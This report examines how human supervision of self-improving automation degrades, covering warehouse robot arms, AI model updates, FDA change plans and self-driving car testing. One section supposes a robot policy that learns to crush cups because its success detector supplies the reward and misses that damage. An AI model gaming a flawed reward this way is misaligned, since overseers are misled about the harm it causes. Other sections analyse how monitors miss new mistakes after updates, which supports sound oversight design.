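Researchers have more evidence on what happens when automation breaks down. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students, compared systems that took over different amounts of a person's task. In general, the more the automation did, the better the work went while it functioned and the worse people performed when it failed and they had to take over. The trade-off was sharpest in the step from systems that only analysed information to systems that also chose what to do. Results varied a good deal between experiments, and the worse performance doesn't necessarily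 reflect lost skill, since people may not have been following what the system was doing.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so they prefer to build general principles inductively rather than deduce predictions from experiments. If they are right, the meta-analysis is better evidence that the trade-off can occur than of its likely size in a particular warehouse.

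Skill loss could matter more for a learning system, because the supervisor's corrections become training data. In *Q-OIL*, people's corrections already scored worse than ordinary demonstrations. A supervisor who is out of practice may still rescue the bottle, but with clumsy movements that the arm learns to copy.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Engineers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, so a company that stopped training its supervisors because its robots had improved would be going against her advice.

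### Keeping supervisors alert

Researchers have had little success in reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was to insert short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, then return to rare targets without feedback. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which can cause problems of their own.

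Telling people about their misses may also help. In a simulated mammography task by Kunar and colleagues, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to report one, the reverse of the usual pattern. It's unclear how long this effect would last once people realised the feedback was misleading.

Another option is to plant mistakes for the supervisor to find. Bainbridge advised against making a control system fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting old failures among recordings for review carries less risk. If the arm botches one pick in 1,000, adding 20 old failures to 1,000 recorded picks raises the share of bad picks from 0.1% to about 2%. But planted cases aren't necessarily better than looking twice. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding them didn't improve cancer detection over double screening.

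Planted mistakes help measure reviewers' alertness, even if they don't increase it. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted mistakes probably finds about 60% of the real ones, if the real ones are equally easy to spot. Anthropic ran a similar check on its testers by planting dangerous commands among routine requests for approval, where people may approve things out of habit.

### How many mistakes escape

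For customers, the share of mistakes that the supervisor catches matters less than how many get through. Gaube and colleagues likewise define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The number of escaped errors is

escaped errors = number of picks × error rate × share of mistakes missed

Suppose the supervisor catches 80% of the arm's mistakes at first but only 50% after it has improved. These catch rates are invented, but a drop of this kind would be consistent with the search experiments. The last row shows what happens if the company then uses the improved arms for ten times as many picks:

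| Picks a day | Error rate | Mistakes | Share caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the second row, the supervisor has become much worse at catching mistakes, but only a quarter as many escape. Even a supervisor who caught none would let through just ten, half the original number. Someone who already misses 20% of mistakes can miss at most five times that share, which is not enough to offset a tenfold improvement in the arm.

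Worse supervision is most likely to cancel out the arm's improvement when the supervisor was very good to begin with. If a supervisor catches 95% of the first 100 mistakes, five escape. Once the arm makes only ten mistakes, the supervisor must catch more than half of them for fewer than five to escape.

The search experiments suggest that as targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them but often fewer in total. If a screener misses 10% of targets when half of all bags contain one, and 40% when 1% do, then in 1,000 bags the screener misses 50 of 500 targets in the first case and four of ten in the second. The screener is four times as likely to miss a given target, but the number missed falls by 92%.

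Wider use can easily reverse the gain. If the company in the example makes four times as many picks, escapes return to 20 a day, and with ten times as many they reach 50. Each customer is still better off than at the start, because escapes have fallen from 2% of picks to 0.5%, but the total harm has grown. If one person now has to watch all ten arms, they may also catch much less than half of the mistakes. If they catch only 20%, 80 mistakes escape each day.

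The formula also gives every escape equal weight. If the arm's remaining mistakes are ten times as damaging on average, the five that escape do more damage in total than the original 20 did. In some jobs a single escape can be fatal, as in the 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona.

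## What happens to supervision when an update changes the mistakes?

After a month with the warehouse arm, its supervisor knows which picks it tends to get wrong and how often. Suppose it makes ten mistakes in a day's 1,000 picks, eight of them on the 100 bottles. A supervisor who has noticed this can look up for each bottle and pack boxes the rest of the time. Watching only the bottles takes 33 minutes, compared with five and a half hours for every pick, and prevents 80% of the day's mistakes if the supervisor catches every mistake on a bottle.

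Then engineers install a retrained policy that halves the arm's mistakes to five a day, one on a bottle and four on soft packets. A supervisor who still watches only the bottles now misses four mistakes a day instead of two. Interventions fall from eight a day to one, so anyone tracking the intervention rate would think the update had gone very well.

### An assistant that changes halfway through

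In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether a more accurate system can leave people worse off. Their motivating example is a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these mistakes and may act on them.

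The researchers hired people for the experiment through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker judged 150 box-like objects with the help of an assistant called Marvin. Marvin labelled each object as defective or not, and the worker either accepted the label or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer. The researchers set the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. But they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, because its mistakes depended on visible features. It might, for example, mislabel every blue square.

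Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. A worker who knew exactly which objects Marvin got wrong would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. Another group got a compatible update, which introduced no new mistakes. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. The last group got an incompatible update, which introduced mistakes on objects Marvin used to get right.

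The payoffs show what was at stake. This table gives the average earnings per object after each update, assuming that all the mistakes after the incompatible one fall on objects the worker had learned to trust:

| Update | Worker keeps old habits | Worker learns the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Incompatible | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

For a worker who had already mastered the old pattern, the better assistant was worth at most 0.2 cents more per object. Over the remaining 75 objects, that came to at most 15 cents, slightly less than the 16 cents it cost to accept a single wrong answer.

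Compatible updates raised the workers' scores. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate, but workers who received it scored lower than workers who had no update. Their scores dropped after the update and then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but the size of the effect depends on the design. The penalty for a wrong answer was deliberately high. The new pattern also involved three features instead of two, and Bansal and colleagues found that patterns with more features are harder to learn. Only workers with the compatible update could ignore the extra feature without losing anything, so some of the shortfall may come from the harder pattern. Workers who used the improved Marvin for long enough might also earn back what they lost because of the update.

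In one way, the game was easier than real supervision. Workers saw the result of every decision, so they soon found out that the pattern had changed. The warehouse supervisor isn't looking when the arm drops a soft packet, and may not hear about it until a customer complains. But the supervisor can tell a bad pick from a good one without help, which Marvin's workers could not.

This problem is also separate from how much people trust a system in general. A worker could have known that Marvin was right 85% of the time and still accepted the 15% of its answers that were wrong.

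### Training that penalises new mistakes

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people can rely on with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

An update that introduces no new mistakes scores 100%. The score counts new mistakes in every case, which is stricter than any one supervisor needs. New mistakes on bottles would do little harm in the warehouse, because the supervisor is already watching the bottles. But a developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them has learned, so avoiding new mistakes everywhere is simpler.

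For a very reliable system, the score can be falsely reassuring. If the old policy would have handled all four of the soft packets that the new one drops, the update scores 986 ÷ 990, or 99.6%, even though four of the new policy's five mistakes are new and the number of escaped errors has doubled. The share of mistakes that are new would warn the supervisor better.

The researchers tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates by training classifiers to predict which convicts would reoffend, which borrowers would default and which hospital patients would die. For each of two common types of classifier, they trained a first version on 200 cases and a second on 5,000. The second version ranked people by risk more accurately every time, but compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

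At the lowest score, the second version is still right about only 40% of the cases the first got right. If the first is right about 70 cases in 100, the second keeps 28 of these and can be right about 58 at most, even if it corrects all 30 of the first version's mistakes. A classifier can rank cases better and still be right less often at a particular cut-off, so the two results don't contradict each other. But this would be a poor example of an update that is right more often and still makes many new mistakes.

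Ordinary training takes no account of the old version. It penalises the classifier according to how little probability it gave to the right answer, whether or not the old version got the case right. The remedy is to add a second penalty, which Bansal and colleagues call dissonance:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × ordinary penalty on cases the old version got right

If λ is 2, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on a case that it got wrong. Training therefore pushes the classifier strongly toward preserving the old version's successes.

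The drawback is that training gives relatively less weight to the cases the old version got wrong, where there is most to gain. As λ rises, compatibility improves and accuracy eventually suffers. In tests on all three kinds of prediction, developers could generally avoid some new mistakes with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance considerably more. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the fuller version of the work, likewise concludes that this kind of training can make updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

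The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable. In one variant, the new version copied the old one's mistakes along with its successes.

The tests used small classifiers, so they don't show how large the trade-off would be for today's models. The method would also be harder to apply to the warehouse arm, because the arm may lift a bottle on one attempt and drop it on the next, while a classifier gives the same answer each time it is given the same case. Engineers would need to repeat each pick to know which ones the old policy could reliably make.

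Developers could instead tell people what has changed. Bansal and colleagues see this as a useful addition, but they point out that updates may come too often for repeated training, that a single update can change many decisions, and that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a way people can understand. Cursor can update its coding model every five hours, which leaves little time to learn where each version fails. A system could also show a confidence score with each answer, but classifiers' scores are often unreliable.

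### When the old standard is too crude

An update can also leave the supervisor with mistakes that are harder to recognise. Suppose the warehouse arm picks up paper cups, and an automatic detector counts a pick as successful if the cup leaves the shelf and stays in the gripper. The detector detects every dropped cup but not crushed ones.

The detector catches every dropped cup but no crushed ones. This hardly matters at first. If the arm drops 95 cups a day and crushes five, the detector catches 95% of the mistakes. After retraining, the arm drops only five cups a day but still crushes five. The detector now catches only 50% of the mistakes, although it works as it did before.

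If the detector also supplies the reward for training, an update can make the policy's mistakes worse. Luo and colleagues point out in their review of self-improving robots that a check of whether a grasp succeeded can miss problems it doesn't sense, and training can then reinforce the error. Here, a crushed cup earns the same reward as an intact one. Because a firmer grip prevents drops, the policy may learn to squeeze harder, and restoring the old software won't repair any cups it has crushed.

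The people who judge the arm's work then need a finer standard too. In the first week, they may only need to check whether the arm picked up the cup. Later, someone has to decide how large a dent counts as damage and check for dents that size. This takes longer than seeing whether a cup has fallen, which adds to the time needed to collect examples as mistakes become rarer.

A new standard also makes old records misleading. Some recordings labelled as successes show crushed cups, so someone has to relabel them before the next round of training. To compare the old and new policies, engineers have to score both by the same standard. Retraining raises the arm's success rate from 90.5% to 99.5% by the old standard, and from 90% to 99% by the new one. If engineers switched standards after retraining, the success rate would appear to fall from 99.5% to 99%, although the arm hadn't changed.

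This argument is based on how detectors and labels work, not on measurements showing that later mistakes are always subtler. In Road Runner, for instance, the late failure was an obvious death, like the early ones.

### What to recheck after an update

The cup detector's 95% catch rate was an average over drops and crushed cups in the proportions that the old policy produced. In general,

share caught = sum over types of mistake (share of mistakes of that type × share of that type caught)

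An update can change the first term for every type of mistake, so the result can change even if the detector doesn't. It may also introduce a type of mistake that nobody has tested the detector on.

Some safeguards are likely to survive updates better than others. The Pong classifier worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, probably because the forbidden zone was in the same place whichever agent was playing. A check that directly detects harm, such as a camera that looks for dented cups, has a similar advantage. Checks that look for signs of trouble may be less reliable after an update. If the old policy hesitated before it dropped something and the new one doesn't, an alarm based on hesitation will miss the new drops. An alarm for unusual movements may keep stopping the arm because the new policy has learned a better grip.

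Engineers therefore need to test the detector on picks made by the new policy, as well as on recordings of old failures. They have to measure missed mistakes and false alarms separately, since one can improve while the other gets worse. Someone also needs to inspect a random sample of the picks the detector passed, to find the mistakes it missed.

Replacing the policy and the detector on the same day makes the results hard to interpret. If alarms fall by half, the arm may be making fewer mistakes or the detector may be missing more of them. Running the old and new detectors on the same recordings would help engineers tell which has happened.

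Hardware changes can call for the same checks. Luo and colleagues note that grippers wear, that calibration drifts, and that a correction learned with one gripper may not work with another. Even if the detector's software stays the same for a year, the conditions it was tested under may no longer hold.

Much of this assurance work has to be repeated with every release. A company that updates its arm every night has to automate most of these tests, do them less thoroughly or accept more uncertainty about the mistakes that go undetected.

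### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers generally have to apply again when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves through frequent retraining could therefore require a long series of applications.

When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The August 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the current guidance, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing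 and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

In its December 2024 edition, the FDA says manufacturers should list in advance a limited number of specific changes and state how often they expect to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update. If devices adapt to individual hospitals, a doctor who works at two of them may have to learn two patterns of mistakes.

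For each change, the plan should then cover

- how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test cases separate from the training cases
- what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the software it may alter
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks set beforehand
- how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The manufacturer should compare each new version of the device's software with both the original and the version it replaces. Suppose the original detects 90 of 100 tumours, and an update passes if it detects at most one fewer than the version before it. Ten updates could each pass this test and still leave the software detecting only 80, a decline that a comparison with the original would reveal.

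If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. FDA also suggests that manufacturers plan tests for high-risk groups of patients and check that an improvement, such as finding more tumours, doesn't make something else unacceptably worse, such as the number of false alarms. In the hospital example, testing elderly patients separately could reveal the new mistakes that accompanied the rise from 95% to 98%.

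The manufacturer does most of the checking. For each change, it has to produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. The FDA does much of its work at the start, when it reviews the plan, and doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. A plan reduces the number of applications, but manufacturers still have to test their changes and may need clinicians to examine new cases and agree on the right answers.

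The guidance consists of recommendations, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August 2025 edition, breaking the plan can put a device in violation of the rules on adulterated or misbranded products. Most changes to the plan itself require a new application.

Other regulators may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies could do so. The US rules are still developing. FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft advice on these devices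 in fiscal 2027 and to finalise broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives.

Doctors and other users still have to learn how each new version behaves. The FDA recommends telling them about differences in performance and known problems that an update has fixed, and training them where appropriate. It also asks manufacturers to consider whether tests on stored cases are enough or whether people need to use the updated device. For example, a test of Marvin on stored objects would have shown that its accuracy had risen from 80% to 85%, but not that the people using it were earning less.

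## What has the testing of self-driving cars shown?

Road tests of self-driving cars have produced the longest public record of people supervising a system that engineers improve from its failures. California has required companies to report on these tests since 2014. A test car normally carries a driver, who is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over at any time, according to a January 2026 draft of the state's rules (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *Modified Regulatory Text*, 2026). Some companies have removed the driver, so the record also shows what happened to the driver's work.

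### How a takeover becomes a new release

In early 2018, Uber's self-driving division kept 40 cars at a centre in Tempe, Arizona, to test its driving system and collect data for improving it. It employed 254 operators there to supervise the cars, more than six per car, and 16 supervisors to oversee the operators.

An operator could take control by steering, braking or accelerating. A tablet then showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially dangerous situation and the other for odd behaviour in a harmless situation. The operator pressed an icon if possible, then reported the takeover to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. Operators could also tag an event, such as a stopped school bus or a strange manoeuvre, without taking over.

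These tags help engineers find the important moments in hours of recordings. If an operator brakes because the car has misjudged a cyclist, staff can label the cyclist correctly and retrain the software, much as engineers do with the warehouse arm. Before installing the new version on the cars, they can replay the situation in a simulator to see whether it brakes by itself.

### What the car detected in Tempe

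On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and cameras. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

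| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
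| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had detected her in plenty of time but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to predict where she was going. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians.

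Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software wouldn't brake that hard just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

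Uber had also disabled the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

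She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the road was lit well enough to see the pedestrian. Someone who started braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The operator looked back at the road only about one second before impact.

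About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the driving system was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and soon switched the system back on. So she could respond promptly to an alert, but the alert for the crash itself came only a fifth of a second before impact.

### Two operators become one

When this operator began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat beside them with a laptop, monitored the car's planned path and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It said the new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars.

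The change halved the number of people needed in each car, but the remaining operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Uber also lost a second person who could watch the road and, as NTSB points out, whose presence reminded the operator to do the job. Using the tablet didn't distract her in this case, since she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes, but a colleague in the next seat might well have objected to the television show.

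Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but Uber said supervisors spot-checked the videos infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only when it found a violation, so nobody can tell how many checks it took to find those 18.

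Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures how closely someone watches the road.

### How attention changes over time

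The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

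The investigators called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and cited laboratory research, including the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The operator was clearly complacent, but one crash can't show that the car's reliability made her so. She might have watched television even on her first solo shift. Videos of her 73 earlier laps could have shown whether she looked away more as she got used to the car, but there is no sign that anyone compared them.

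Measuring how attention changes requires following the same drivers over time, as Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) did in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts for a month and used video to see how often the drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. Some of the cars had partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. After a month, drivers using it were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start.

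The study is better evidence than the crash that the same people change their behaviour over time, though its sample was small. The cars' software wasn't being retrained on these drivers' corrections, so their growing familiarity was enough to change their behaviour without any improvement in the system. The study measured what drivers did with their hands and eyes, but not how many hazards they missed.

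Inattention has also contributed to crashes in ordinary cars with partial automation. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018. It put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Previously, operators could drive for up to ten hours. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

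Engineers also changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

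These changes more than doubled the human time Uber used per mile of testing, even though the software had improved. The Tempe car had completed its 11.2-mile loop in about 23.5 minutes, an average of 29 mph, so one operator spent about 35 hours supervising 1,000 miles. After the crash, Uber limited the car to 25 mph and had two people supervise it, so the same distance took at least 80 hours of their combined time. Supervisors also had to review the new reports of inattention.

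The new speed limit makes it hard to tell how much each change helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but it was testing at 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The result might have been different at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

For years, the best-known figures on self-driving cars came from California's annual disengagement reports. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement occurred when the system switched off because it detected a failure, or when a test driver had to take immediate control for safety. In a car without a driver, it occurred when the system was switched off to protect passengers or the public.

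People often divided the miles a company drove by its disengagements and treated the result as a safety score. Suppose three test drivers each cover 10,000 miles in identical cars that make ten dangerous mistakes:

| Test driver | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Needless takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distracted | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2,000 |
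| Nervous | 10 | 0 | 10 | 500 |

The distracted driver gets the best score because five mistakes went unnoticed. Companies can also raise the figure by choosing easy roads or lower it by choosing hard ones, and they can differ in which takeovers they report. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites the overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety as a reason for replacing the reports.

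The reports also left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says the reports excluded simulation, private roads, tests in other states and services running under a deployment permit, which allows commercial operation. So the figures covered less of a company's driving as it moved from testing to carrying passengers. The DMV says the reports weren't designed to compare companies.

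Miles per disengagement is an even worse measure of workload, because it leaves out the time drivers spend watching. At an average of 25 mph, a driver spends 40 hours supervising 1,000 miles, whether they take over ten times or never.

### What California counts now

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and abolished disengagement reports. California Assembly Transportation Committee lists what companies must report instead:

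- crashes and total miles driven
- system failures that led a test driver to take over
- hard braking during tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely.

Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, about 7 mph, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a December 2025 draft that called for monthly reports of system failures in driverless testing and quarterly reports from companies with deployment permits.

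These measures are more clearly linked to safety, but they may miss some useful takeovers. In Tempe, the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It was working as Uber had designed it, but the design was inadequate. If an attentive operator had braked and saved the pedestrian, Uber might not have counted this as a takeover in response to a system failure, depending on how it interpreted the rule. Under the old definition, it would clearly have been a disengagement.

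The new reports also don't measure how much routine help cars get from remote staff. If a car stops in traffic and a remote employee's advice gets it moving again, nobody has to retrieve or drive it, so the stop doesn't count as an immobilisation. A company could therefore report few immobilisations because its cars rarely need help or because it has many people helping them.

### Taking the driver out

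California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer commercial driverless service. For ordinary cars, each testing phase requires 50,000 miles. At 25 mph, that is 2,000 hours in the driver's seat, or roughly one person's working year. It is far too few miles to measure how often a car would kill someone.

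Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, has gone furthest in removing drivers. Waymo says in *Advice, Not Control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week.

That is about 43 cars per agent. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At 25 mph, test drivers would have needed 160,000 hours to supervise four million miles. On these assumptions, remote assistance takes about 93% less time than having a test driver in every car, not counting the work of everyone else who supports the service.

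The ratio of 43 also doesn't show how busy the agents are, because some cars are parked or charging and agents may spend time waiting. Estimating the agents' workload and the fan-out Waymo could safely reach would require knowing how often cars request help and how long each request takes.

### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven replied, including Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, but none told him how many requests for help its vehicles make per mile. Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised this lack of transparency and described inconsistent safety practices across the industry.

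Waymo says in its letter that its agents don't continuously watch the cars. A car sends a request for help when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an agent might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. Each interaction typically lasts seconds, and the agent can then help another car.

Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen significantly as its software has improved, as one would expect of a system that learns from its failures, but it keeps the figures confidential. It says that cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, which means that the number of requests overstates how much advice people give. But the number of answers could understate the work, because an agent may have started to examine a scene before the car resolved the problem itself.

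About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and other complex events. Its members can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, which is Waymo's only form of remote driving. Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

Tesla's remote staff can do more. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. This is one commentator's reading, and crash reports can't show how often staff intervene when there is no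 crash.

California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who advise a car, from remote drivers, who do any of the driving in real time. Both need a driving licence and training. *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026), a report on the seven companies by Senator Markey's office, argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody is in the car to act as a backup.

### Tesla's drivers and safety monitors

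Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, initially with an employee on board as a safety monitor. By August 2026, the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without monitors, as Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car by late July and more than a million by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo was driving four times that distance every week in February.

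Tesla also sells its driving software to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The owners supervise the software and have to keep watching the road. Unlike Uber's operators, they are unpaid and don't work for the company that develops the system, so a count of Tesla's paid test drivers and monitors would leave out a great deal of human supervision.

### Where the work went

When Waymo removes a driver, most of the watching time disappears, because nobody watches that car continuously. Some of the other work moves elsewhere:

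| Work | With a test driver | In a driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Driver, throughout the trip | The car |
| Handling confusing situations | Driver takes over | The car, sometimes with a remote assistant's advice |
| Moving a stuck car | Driver | Remote staff, field crews or emergency workers |
| Recording mistakes | Driver tags events and reports takeovers | Software logs events and analysts review them |
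| Checking the supervisors | Managers review driver videos | Managers audit remote sessions and retest staff |
| Checking new software | Engineers and test drivers | Engineers and test drivers |

Remote assistance can also reduce the need for help later. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% by 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. This suggests that Motional largely solved one common problem, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. As with the parcel-picking robots, the requests that remain may be less familiar to the people answering them.

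Remote staff have the hardest time when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. A driver in each car could have dealt with a dark traffic light without waiting for help. Some of the work fell on the city's emergency services, and Waymo's staffing figures don't include it.

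Waymo later updated its software to handle such blackouts better. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, so they need enough people for emergencies as well as ordinary days. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that when its staff are too busy, it can bring in more remote staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of available cars.

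A driver also does things that nobody would record as an intervention. In October 2023, a human driver in another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Someone behind the wheel would probably have kept the car still, realising that a person might be trapped.

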